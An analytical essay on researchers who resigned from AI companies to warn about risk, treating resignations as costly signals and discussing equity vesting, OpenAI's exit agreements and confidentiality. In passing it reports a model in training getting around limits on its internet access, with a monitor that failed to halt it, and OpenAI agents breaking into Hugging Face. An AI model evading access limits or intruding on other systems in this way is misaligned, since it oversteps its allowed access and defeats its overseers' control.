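# Resigning to speak freely as a costly signal of concern about AI risk

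## Who has left AI companies to warn about risk

Since 2023, several researchers have left Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies developing advanced AI, and have then warned the public that the technology is dangerous. Some of them gave up company shares to do so. People who still work at these companies sometimes give similar warnings, which raises the question of whether a warning deserves more weight when the speaker gave something up to make it.

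The best-known case is Jacob Coxon, who did research for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and it would be self-improving if it built its own successors. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported for the Associated Press that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

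Huamani also recorded an old suspicion that AI companies talk about the dangers of their products as a form of advertising, since a machine that could end the world must be very powerful. Coxon wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" in the post, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted at length. Someone engaged in a marketing stunt would also deny it, but the next day he gave a stronger reason to believe him. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so no longer had anything "to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

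Economists would call the post on its own cheap talk, a claim the speaker loses nothing by making. A costly signal is an act that conveys information because someone without the belief or quality it indicates would lose too much by doing it. Suppose one employee of an AI laboratory thinks AI may well kill everyone, and a colleague finds the idea silly. Either can write a warning and keep their job, so a stranger who reads only the warning will have a hard time telling them apart. If the warning comes with a resignation and the loss of a large sum, the worried employee might still go through with it. The colleague has much less reason to, unless leaving brings other rewards.

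A commitment that requires little sacrifice at first can require a great deal later. In 2018, AI researchers including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Signing required little sacrifice. After Google made a contract with the US Department of Defense in 2026, Turner (2026) argued in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that anyone at Google who had signed now had to explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit. One reader commented that it is worth learning to notice "when people are paying zero cost for their signaling of moral principle".

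### How AI companies pay in shares

Much of what a person can lose by leaving an AI company is equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to them. Young technology companies pay staff partly in equity to save cash and give people a reason to stay. The company promises a number of shares at hiring and transfers them in instalments, a process known as vesting. Employees already own their vested equity, but they receive the unvested equity only if they stay long enough.

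A common vesting schedule runs for four years and begins with a "cliff", an initial period during which nothing vests. A researcher granted 4,800 shares on this schedule, with a one-year cliff and monthly vesting after that, would take nothing if she left after eleven months and 1,200 shares if she left just after a year. After thirty months she would keep 3,000 and forfeit the other 1,800. Companies tend to add new grants as the old ones run down, so a valued employee nearly always has unvested shares to lose, but the amount varies a good deal with the date she leaves. Coxon said that Anthropic's cliff is six months. He had been there for four months, though he kept shares in OpenAI from his earlier job.

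Shares can also be hard to turn into money. Google's parent company trades on a stock exchange, so someone who leaves Google can normally sell vested shares within days. OpenAI and Anthropic were both still private when Coxon left. A private company's shares have no open market. Investors set the price at occasional funding rounds, and owners can usually sell only with the company's permission or in sales it organises. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who follows OpenAI closely, has claimed that OpenAI can permanently bar former staff from selling their vested equity, and that it still had this power in July 2025. If this reading of the terms is right, a person could leave OpenAI with valuable shares but depend on the goodwill of the company she was about to criticise to sell them.

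Giving up unvested shares in September 2026 was expensive because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, which would let employees sell their shares. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) says that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public in June and was reportedly aiming for mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly hoping for a valuation of more than $1 trillion, with a listing date that had slipped towards 2027.

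### The departures, 2023 to 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Turing Award and later a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is usually named first. He left Google in the spring of 2023. Martins (2023) reposted some of his remarks to the press on a blog.

The next group left OpenAI in 2024, some of them from its Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, covered the exit of Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever. A few weeks later, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from other firms published a letter arguing that the public should not trust the leading AI companies. William Saunders, who signed the letter, had left earlier that year and explained why in The Atlantic's *OpenAI Is Just Facebook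 Now*. When Steven Adler announced the following January that he had left OpenAI, Fortune (2025) mentioned Leike's exit alongside his.

Nolan observes that Anthropic, which presents itself as the most safety-minded of these companies, had largely escaped such rebukes. That changed in 2026. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February, the same week that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI, and Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported the two departures together. Alex Turner announced his resignation from Google DeepMind in July, after more than two years there. Asianet Newsable reported that Bilal Chughtai, also of Google DeepMind, went public on LinkedIn the Monday after Coxon's post. David Robinson's exit from OpenAI made news in October. He announced it in an essay in The Atlantic, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards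 for AI risks* (2026) summarised. Zarkesh left Anthropic without such a letter, then published the most recent account, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), three months later.

The table uses one abbreviation, AGI, for artificial general intelligence: AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.

| Date | Who, and in what role | Stated reason | What was said |
|---|---|---|---|
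| Spring 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, senior researcher, Google | To warn about AI without weighing Google's interests | Companies should not scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it" |
| Early 2024 | William Saunders, safety researcher, OpenAI | Product launches ahead of safety | Told The Atlantic that the companies' behaviour is "really not in the public interest" |
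| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher, OpenAI | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly around the arrival of AGI | Gave that reason on the online forum LessWrong |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, co-lead of Superalignment, OpenAI | Disagreement with the leadership over priorities | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
| January 2025 (made public) | Steven Adler, safety researcher, OpenAI | The race to AGI | Called the race a risky gamble |
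| 9 February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, head of Safeguards Research, Anthropic | Difficulty of acting on one's values; no single cause given | "the world is in peril" |
| 11 February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, researcher, OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT, and its potential to manipulate users | Wrote in the New York Times of "deep reservations" |
| July 2026 (made public) | Alex Turner, alignment researcher, Google DeepMind | Google's contract with the Pentagon | "I couldn't stay at Google in good conscience" |
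| About August 2026; explained 26 November | Shaya Zarkesh, head of a research infrastructure team, Anthropic | Doubt that Anthropic's existence makes the world better off | Anthropic has "significantly accelerated the AI race" |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, model-training researcher, Anthropic | A race to self-improving AI that could escape control | "Neither company is acting responsibly" |
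| 14 September 2026 (made public) | Bilal Chughtai, safety researcher, Google DeepMind | AI capabilities outrunning the means of controlling them | "AI has the potential to kill us all" |
| 3 October 2026 (made public) | David Robinson, head of transparency work on the safety team, OpenAI | Too little care for the size of the stakes | OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" |

Some well-known people who warned about AI risk after leaving a company did not resign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the Superalignment team, became one of the most widely read writers on AI risk in 2024, but OpenAI had dismissed him that spring, alleging a leak that he disputes. He may be sincere, but he did not choose to give up the job, so losing it cannot count as a costly signal of his concern.

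Departures without a publicly stated reason can't be counted as warnings about risk either. When Jeff Dean left Google in the summer of 2026, Turner welcomed his departure as a way of honouring the 2018 pledge, but conceded that no public information connected it with the Pentagon contract. Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, quit within a day of each other in the week that Sharma and Hitzig left. Entrepreneur magazine included them in the same wave of alarmed staff, but reported no statement from either about risk.

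### What they were objecting to

Press coverage tends to group these departures together, but the reasons for them vary more than the headlines suggest. Many were motivated by fear of losing control of AI, meaning that AI systems will come to act against their makers' intentions and nobody will be able to correct or stop them. Hinton, Coxon and Chughtai all expressed this fear directly. Chughtai argued that methods for training an AI system to "deeply want what we want" are still rudimentary, while the systems themselves are improving much faster.

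Leike, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Robinson and Zarkesh complained more about how companies behave, though most of them plainly feared that careless companies might bring about a loss of control. Their complaints differ, and Robinson's is about operations. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current framework for handling severe risks and overseen the safety reports for twelve major launches, according to *Служител на OpenAI напусна и призова за защити като в АЕЦ*, a report on his essay in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. In one of his examples, a model in training got around limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to halt the model automatically, as it should have. He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection, so that one human error cannot end in disaster.

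Coxon made no accusation of that sort. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to get ahead of its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of his Wall Street Journal interview, he thought Anthropic's safety efforts were genuine and had joined because of them. He had come to believe that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. His exit is evidence of how one insider judges the race, but he did not claim to have found anything hidden inside Anthropic.

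Hitzig's objection was unrelated to extinction. Turner objected to a contract that, in his account, put no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Google replied that it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and the use of AI in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Mayrhofer, a Google security director, resigned over the same contract. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* reported that he described himself as a pacifist unwilling to work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare. Counting all these people as warning about runaway AI would inflate the number.

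A resignation is a costly signal only of the concern that prompted it. Turner resigned over a military contract. Since then he has often spoken about rogue AI agents and the need for the United States and China to slow down together, for instance in NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*. He worked for years on keeping AI under human control, which is a good reason to listen to him on that subject, but his resignation is not a costly signal of everything he has said since.

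Sharma's reasons for leaving are harder to identify, and Entrepreneur noted that he never specified them. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) highlighted his worry about bioterrorism and his complaint that his team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". He had evidently become unhappy about something serious, but an outsider cannot say with much confidence which belief his departure is evidence for.

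Zarkesh left in part because he was no longer confident that Anthropic was good for the world. He then spent three months talking to people at other laboratories, in AI safety and in the media, and by his own account became far more convinced than he had been when he left. His resignation is evidence of the doubts he had in August. He made his firmer case in November, after he had already made whatever sacrifice leaving required, so that case has to be judged on its arguments.

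Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 largely because he believed that the world would be better off if people who understood the risks of AGI were the ones developing it. He now doubts where that belief leads, and he writes in his letter that he did not see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left. He seems to have been sincere both times, so his sincerity cannot tell us which judgement is correct. For each person in the table, we therefore need to ask separately whether they believe their warning and whether they are right.

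## What leaving frees a person to say

People who work at an AI company rarely say everything they think about it in public. They feel loyal to colleagues, own shares whose price their words could affect, must follow company rules about talking to journalists, and have signed contracts that limit what they can say. Resigning removes some of these constraints at once, but others last for years or for life. Anyone weighing a former employee's warning needs to know which constraints remain, because someone who isn't allowed to describe what she saw may sound the same as someone who saw nothing.

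### Loyalty, share prices and press rules

Employees may hold back out of loyalty even when no contract restricts what they say. If a famous researcher calls AI dangerous, journalists will ask what that implies about the researcher's employer, and colleagues will have to deal with the answer. Someone who thinks their company is more careful than its rivals may be especially reluctant to embarrass it.

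Resigning weakens this tie but doesn't always break it, because some reasons to stay quiet can remain after a person leaves. In 2024 several former OpenAI employees commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post about the contracts the company gave departing staff. One of them, who had gone to work at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, thought that AI companies had plenty of informal ways to punish a critic. They could become less keen to collaborate on research, enforce secrecy more strictly against that person, or make life harder for friends who still worked there. The commenter added that many researchers want to be neutral experts, not campaigners.

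Employees who own shares in their company gain when its valuation rises, so they may play down its problems or exaggerate the power of its products. Coxon had this in mind when he told Mills that he no longer gained from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still owned OpenAI shares, but he criticised OpenAI too, so the warning is hard to explain as an attempt to protect those shares.

Other people leave with much of their wealth still in the company. Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started his own business. He could not yet sell his vested OpenAI shares, which he described as "this huge proportion of my net worth", and he worried about what would happen to them. Ho has as much reason as many current employees to hope that nobody damages OpenAI's valuation. The commenter from METR sold all their OpenAI shares in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest, but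 had to wait for one of the company's occasional sales. OpenAI had not let them donate the shares or give them to a colleague. Resigning therefore ends the financial interest only if the person leaves without shares or manages to sell them.

Companies commonly require staff to get permission before discussing their work with journalists, and they can dismiss people who don't. According to CNN, Google fired an engineer in July 2022 who had claimed that one of its unreleased AI systems was sentient. Google said he had violated its employment and data security policies. Rules enforced by the threat of dismissal no longer constrain someone who has resigned, but duties to protect company data normally continue. If the engineer had resigned before making his claim, Google could not have fired him, but it could still have objected to him revealing details of an unreleased product.

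### Hinton's departure from Google

Hinton had worked part-time on AI at Google for a decade when he left. According to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, he told the company of his decision in March 2023 and spoke to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on Thursday 27 April. The New York Times published its interview with him the following Monday. Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. He no longer thought that AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. He worried that companies were racing each other with little regulation, and that AI would eliminate jobs and leave people unable to tell what was true.

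Readers could easily have taken the interview as an attack on Google, and Hinton corrected that impression on Twitter the same day. He wrote that he had left to discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company "has acted very responsibly". But Popular Science noted that Bloomberg had interviewed Google employees the month before and found that many believed there had been "ethical lapses" in the company's AI work.

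Hinton's tweet did not accuse Google of silencing him, and he had spoken about the harms of AI while he worked there. According to CNN, he warned graduating students in Mumbai in 2021 about autonomous weapons. He said he found them much more terrifying than the prospect of robots taking over, which he thought was "a very long way off". Two years later he left his job partly to talk about machines becoming smarter than people. Popular Science dates his alarm to 2022, when private companies' progress began to worry him. His resignation seems to have freed him to discuss a fairly recent change of mind, probably not a view he had kept to himself for a decade.

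Geoffrey Hinton probably gave up little by leaving Google. He was 75, worked part-time, had a Turing Award, and could sell any vested shares on the stock market. If he meant to retire around then anyway, he lost perhaps a few months of pay. Someone in his position who was only mildly concerned about AI could have done the same, so his resignation is weak evidence of how strongly he held his view.

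Leaving Google also made Hinton's warning more believable, because listeners had less reason to suspect that he was shielding the company or advertising its products. That doesn't prove he was honest, but it removes one ground for doubt. He praised Google as he left, which makes a grudge unlikely. He was also criticising a technology for which he had received much of the credit, and scientists don't often do that. He could have said the same things while still at Google, but people would have wondered what he was leaving out.

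Hinton's case also suggests that people who stay hold back. He was about as secure as an employee can be and thought Google behaved well, yet he still felt he could not speak about AI without weighing the effect on the company. A junior researcher with a mortgage and unvested shares presumably holds back a good deal more.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids criticism of the employer. It can cover true statements, whereas defamation law generally concerns false ones. Companies often offer departing staff extra severance pay for signing one. A person who would rather be free to speak can turn down the money and be no worse off than if the company had never offered it.

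Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published by the news site Vox on 17 May, that OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement forbidding them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. The agreement also forbade them to acknowledge that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all of their vested equity, which they had already earned and which for many was worth millions of dollars.

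*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces some of the agreement's wording. Signatories promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, and accepted liability for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if they broke the agreement. The post argued that a single critical blog post could in principle ruin a signatory. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, thought the post had interpreted another clause too broadly. The commenter from METR had since received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, and had always assumed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism.

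A clause can keep people quiet even if a court would never enforce it, because few people want to risk their savings to find out. Hilton had signed about a year before the story broke, and The Decoder quotes him as saying he did so "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity".

On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted an apology in which he admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said that OpenAI had never used it and that he had not known about it. Four days later Vox published a second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Gizmodo summarised it as suggesting that Altman did know, because he and other senior executives had signed documents that put former employees' equity at risk. Altman's signature was on papers from April 2023 that gave OpenAI broad power over the shares. This does not prove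 that he knew, since executives sometimes sign documents they haven't read, but it makes his explanation harder to accept.

The leaked papers also revealed how OpenAI got people to sign. In two cases the offer expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. OpenAI refused one employee's request for another week, and told another, who asked for two more weeks, that failing to sign "could impact your equity". When one man refused the first version and hired a lawyer, OpenAI instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers (the company's organised share sales) unless he signed. He would still own his shares, but he might have no way to sell them for years.

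OpenAI backed down on 23 May. In a memo reported by CNBC and carried by NBC Los Angeles, it told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel" any vested units (its form of equity), whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release people who had already signed, unless the company had promised not to criticise them in return.

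OpenAI promised not to cancel former employees' shares, but it did not promise to let them sell. It told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it did not expect this to change. Gwern's claim that OpenAI could still bar former staff from selling in 2025 is about this gap. Still, criticising OpenAI after leaving has probably been much less risky since May 2024. If OpenAI has kept its word, David Robinson did not risk having his vested shares cancelled when he published his essay in 2026, whereas a former employee who wrote the same essay in 2023 might have lost all of theirs.

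### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and left in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement. What this might have cost him became public on LessWrong, after a user named simeon_c started a discussion suggesting that donors repay him. Kokotajlo replied that it was unclear how to value the equity he had given up, but that it would probably have been at least 85% of his family's net worth.

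Another user asked Kokotajlo whether 85% meant that the family had $100 and gave up $85, or that it had $15 left after giving up $85. He answered "The latter". The two options are equivalent, but his answer rules out a more modest reading, in which the shares were worth 85% of the family's other assets. On his estimate, the shares were worth more than five times everything else the family owned.

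TIME put their value at about $2 million, a rough number because OpenAI was a private company. If that figure and Kokotajlo's percentage are both right, the family had about $350,000 left.

He was never completely free to speak. In the same discussion he explained that he was still bound by confidentiality obligations he had signed when he joined OpenAI. Refusing the exit agreement had only kept him from taking on new duties. He wrote that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, but added, "I'm not sure what I'd want to say yet". He was also a bit scared of media attention.

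By refusing the agreement, Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to keep the option of speaking, before he had decided whether to use it. Someone who trusted OpenAI would have had little reason to do this, so his refusal is good evidence that he had lost confidence in the company, as he had said on LessWrong. It is less direct evidence of any particular belief about how AI might go wrong. As one commenter pointed out, the agreement would also have prevented him from giving his reason for leaving, because that reason was a criticism of OpenAI.

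In August 2024, he used the freedom he had kept to say that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He also told TIME that "a sane civilization" would not be building this technology until it had a better idea of how to keep it safe.

Kokotajlo appears to have kept his shares. The encyclopedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* says he confirmed in May 2024 that he had kept his vested equity, and simeon_c credits Piper's reporting with pushing OpenAI to give it back. This fits the memo, in which OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed. Many accounts of his resignation still say he gave up millions. The podcaster Dwarkesh wrote more accurately in *AI 2027* that he left "risking millions in equity". The memo did not settle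 whether he could sell the shares.

### Why the expected loss matters

Keeping his shares doesn't make Kokotajlo's resignation less impressive, provided he didn't know beforehand that he would keep them. We want to know what he believed in April 2024, and we can only learn that from the choice as it looked to him then.

If Kokotajlo thought there was a 90% chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat to take $2 million of shares, his expected loss from refusing was $1.8 million. OpenAI backed down in May, so he lost nothing, but he had already shown that he would accept that expected loss to stay free to speak. If he had instead put the chance of losing the shares at 5%, his expected loss would have been only $100,000. An onlooker would see the same refusal in both cases, but it would be much weaker evidence of concern in the second.

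Kokotajlo seems to have believed that he had lost the shares. At least one person in the LessWrong discussion doubted that the threat to take them would hold up in court, and he may have had similar hopes. But he wrote about the equity as something he had already given up, and he reassured readers that his family was "doing fine". According to Piper, he also said publicly that he had been forced to surrender what would probably have become a huge sum. At that point OpenAI had not promised anything to people who refused to sign.

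The shares may also have become far more valuable since then. Investors valued OpenAI at about $80 billion in the spring of 2024, and by September 2026 it reportedly hoped for more than $1 trillion. Shares worth $2 million at the earlier valuation would be worth around $25 million at the later one, ignoring any new shares the company issued. This growth makes his refusal a stronger signal only to the extent that he expected it, which he may have done to some extent, since he thought OpenAI was getting close to AGI.

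If Kokotajlo expected to gain something by refusing, such as fame or a better job, he had less to lose than the value of the shares suggests.

### What confidentiality still covers

A non-disparagement clause restricts what people can say against a company, while a confidentiality obligation restricts the information they can reveal. A researcher who leaves OpenAI after its May 2024 reversal on non-disparagement can call the company reckless and cite newspaper stories and the company's own publications as support. But she probably can't describe the results of an unpublished safety test, or repeat what a manager said about them in a meeting.

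The commenter from METR considered confidentiality the more serious restriction. Any criticism based on what a person had observed inside the company would already break a confidentiality agreement, so the non-disparagement clause added a restriction only on criticism based on public information. If this is right, OpenAI's reversal let former employees state their opinions again, but not present most of the evidence behind them.

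People disagree about how much confidentiality agreements matter in practice. One participant in simeon_c's discussion had signed at least three with OpenAI, for a month of work, an event and a talk. He thought they were reasonable because they left him free to discuss anything he had learned in other ways. Another replied that the agreements for full-time staff seemed much broader, and that people who were unsure what they could legally say usually said nothing about the company. A third added that a trade secret can be what leads a person to expect powerful AI soon. For example, an engineer may have good reason for alarm because of something she saw an unreleased model do, but confidentiality may prevent her from explaining it.

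Confidentiality helps explain why so many warnings from former insiders contain little detail. In a June 2024 open letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, and asked for legal protection for people who do. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group had called OpenAI reckless without offering many details.

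The signatories could not easily give details without breaking their contracts, but people with no damning details to give could have written the same letter. An outsider shouldn't treat the vagueness as a sign that nothing is wrong, or fill the gaps with whatever they already fear. The missing details matter much more for judging whether the warnings are accurate than whether they are sincere. Kokotajlo's refusal can convince us that he distrusted OpenAI even if he never describes what happened there, but we would want those details to judge whether his distrust was justified.

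### Silence under a gag

The exit agreements also affected how outsiders should interpret the silence of people who left OpenAI. William Saunders, who worked on the Superalignment team, resigned on 15 February 2024. He posted on LessWrong that he had left and described some of his work, but did not say why he had quit. When someone asked, he answered "no comment".

An outsider in February could have guessed that Saunders was a private person, or that he had left for family reasons or a better job. He might also have been unhappy with OpenAI and unable to say so, but an outsider could easily have overlooked that explanation. Hardly anyone outside the company knew that an agreement like this existed, because the people who had signed it could not mention it.

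We can use invented numbers to see what a gag does to the evidence. Suppose 100 people leave a company, 40 of them worried about its approach to safety and 60 content. If everyone is free to speak, perhaps 30 of the worried people criticise the company and 10 keep quiet, while 20 of the contented people say something nice and 40 keep quiet. Only 10 of the 50 silent people are worried, so an outsider who learns that someone has stayed silent can lower their estimate of the chance that the person is worried from 40% to 20%.

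Now suppose the company forbids criticism. All 40 worried people keep quiet, along with the same 40 contented ones, so half of the silent people are worried. Silence, which was reassuring when people could speak, is slightly alarming under the gag, because contented people can still offer praise. The effect is small, and it would disappear if nobody ever praised a former employer, because all 100 people would then be silent and an outsider would learn nothing from their silence.

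When Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, he posted that he was confident the company would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike's first message was just "I resigned". The contrast was a hint that Leike was unhappy, but an outsider could not have guessed from it what he said a few days later.

Saunders's "no comment" was a slightly stronger hint than not raising the subject, because someone had asked him directly and a contented person would have had an easy answer. He did have serious criticisms, which he later shared with The Atlantic. But his case doesn't show that everyone who left quietly was hiding something similar. We know about Saunders because he eventually spoke, while people who had nothing to add never gave us a reason to look back at their departures.

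Silence can also lead outsiders to worry too much. Piper described how people wondered, after the May resignations, whether Sutskever and Leike had left in protest at some secret and dangerous project. Leike's explanation was that the company had moved away from putting safety first, which is serious but much less dramatic than the rumours.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 former employees might have signed OpenAI's non-disparagement terms. Only seven people had said publicly that the terms did not bind them, including five who reported that OpenAI had released them. Some of the other former employees worked in AI policy or on safety evaluations, where people might take their silence about OpenAI for approval. One commenter replied that people in those jobs usually avoid criticising individual companies anyway, so as not to seem partisan.

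The post proposed a way to work out who was still barred from criticising OpenAI. The idea was similar to a "warrant canary", a statement some internet companies used to post on their websites saying they had never received a secret government order to hand over customer data. If an order came, a company could delete the statement without breaking the law, and attentive customers would understand. The post asked everyone who was free to criticise OpenAI to say so. As more people did, it would become easier to guess who was not free.

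A man who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 described in the comments how OpenAI emailed to release him from the non-disparagement clause, but not from the clause that forbade him to mention the agreement. He felt unable to tell anyone that he was free until he had written back and got permission. Other people received differently worded emails, in some of which OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all. He admitted that he might have been unusually cautious, but the secrecy rules kept him quiet for a while even though he had no OpenAI shares to lose.

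The silence of former OpenAI staff has been better evidence since May 2024, because most of them can now criticise the company without risking the cancellation of their vested shares. If several hundred of them choose not to, an outsider should be only a little less worried, since they still have confidentiality obligations, friends at the company and in many cases shares they would like to sell. Few former staff criticised OpenAI publicly before 2024, but that silence is even weaker evidence, because the company had asked departing staff since at least 2017 to promise not to criticise it, and from 2019 it could threaten their shares if they refused.

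## What a departure costs, and what it brings in return

News stories about a resignation often mention the value of the shares the person gave up. That figure can be a poor measure of the sacrifice, because people who leave an AI company also lose things that have no price, and may gain things that make up for the loss. A better measure is the net cost, which is everything the person expected to lose by leaving and speaking, minus everything they expected to gain, at the time they decided. Suppose a researcher forfeits shares worth $2 million because a rival has offered her $3 million to join. A newspaper could truthfully report that she gave up $2 million, but she expected to end up $1 million better off.

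### What people lose

Few people who leave an AI company now lose shares that have already vested. OpenAI's threat to cancel them was unusual, and the company withdrew it in May 2024. Most of the loss is in unvested shares, which are easy to overvalue because they are pay for future work. If a researcher has $3 million of shares due to vest over the next two years, she loses them by resigning but can spend those two years working elsewhere. If another employer would pay her the same salary and $2 million in shares over that period, moving costs her $1 million. She loses more if she resigns just before a vesting date, because she has already done most of the work for the next instalment.

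Outsiders can rarely check these amounts. An American company about to list its shares must disclose the holdings of its directors, top executives and largest shareholders, but not those of its researchers. Salaries are a little easier to find, because California requires employers to publish pay ranges in job advertisements. But salary may be the smaller part of a researcher's pay. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per worker, as Fore reported in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (2026).

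A researcher who publicly accuses her employer of recklessness may also find that other AI companies don't want to hire her. Outsiders will almost never see this, because a company has no reason to announce that it decided not to approach someone. The researcher may not know either, and when she resigns she can only guess how many job opportunities she is giving up.

An employee who resigns also loses her influence over decisions and her access to unreleased models, the computing power needed to study them, and colleagues who know what is going on. If she wants to make AI safer, losing this access may matter more than the money, since she can run some experiments only inside a company that builds the most advanced models. Nearly everyone who leaves presumably loses this access, though some may mind more than others.

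Legal risk is mostly invisible too. Court filings are public, but letters from a company's lawyers usually aren't. Someone who sets aside savings in case of a lawsuit also bears a cost, even if nobody ever sues.

### What people gain

Attention is the easiest gain to see, and it can lead to invitations, paid speeches, a book contract or investment. After OpenAI dismissed him, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that was managing more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025. We can count how many people read a resignation letter, but the net cost of resigning depends on how many readers the author expected, and few can have expected millions. Book advances and speaking fees usually stay private.

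Another possible reward is a job at a nonprofit, and there is more money for such jobs than there used to be. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving. Much larger donations, perhaps $40 billion a year, depend on two AI companies listing their shares. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* mentions a similar estimate, by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, of at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Only part of this would go to AI safety, since global health and animal welfare charities are also hoping for it.

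Nonprofits have no shares to offer, so their jobs probably pay much less than those at a leading AI company. American nonprofits have to report the pay of their senior staff in public tax returns, so an outsider can sometimes look up what a former researcher earns, a year or two later. If the donors made their money in AI, the researcher's funding still depends to some extent on the industry's valuations, and might fall if they fell sharply.

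People usually announce a new job at a rival or an investment in their start-up, so outsiders can see these gains. Outsiders normally can't see the pay, or whether the talks began before the resignation. The timing matters because a researcher who resigns with a signed offer takes much less risk than one who only hopes to find something.

Some people also feel relieved to stop doing work they think is wrong. It makes sense to leave this relief out of the calculation, partly because an outsider can't observe it. People who resign freely also generally think leaving is their best option, all things considered. Counting peace of mind as a gain would therefore bring the net cost of almost every voluntary resignation to zero or less, even for Kokotajlo, who risked most of his family's wealth. With relief left out, the net cost is roughly what the same move would have cost a colleague who saw nothing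 wrong with the job.

### Coxon's resignation

People cite Jacob Coxon's departure as a sacrifice more often than any other, and outsiders have to guess much of the calculation. If he had stayed another two months, he would have received his first Anthropic shares in early November, shortly before the company went public on the 19th.

Nobody outside Anthropic seems to know how many shares it had promised Coxon. Suppose it had promised him $1.5 million of shares a year for four years, the same as OpenAI's average. The whole grant would have been $6 million, but counting all of it as his loss would be misleading, because he would have had to work until 2030 to get it. The first instalment, for six months of work, would have been $750,000, and he had already done four of those months. On these numbers, leaving in September instead of November cost him $750,000 in shares and freed two months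 of his time.

His real grant could have been several times larger or smaller. The average at OpenAI includes some very highly paid people, and Anthropic might have paid someone with his experience more than most. The Free Press Journal reports that he was a core contributor to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's most widely used models.

The net cost of leaving also depends on what Coxon expected his shares to be worth in September, not on how their value changed afterwards. At that time, press reports suggested that Anthropic could list at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026) reports that it later sold shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. They opened at $111.50, dropped below $83 on 24 November and closed at $91.88 three days later. If Coxon believed the most optimistic reports, he expected to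 lose about a third more than his shares would have been worth at the listing price. He would also have had to wait for the money. WFTV reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

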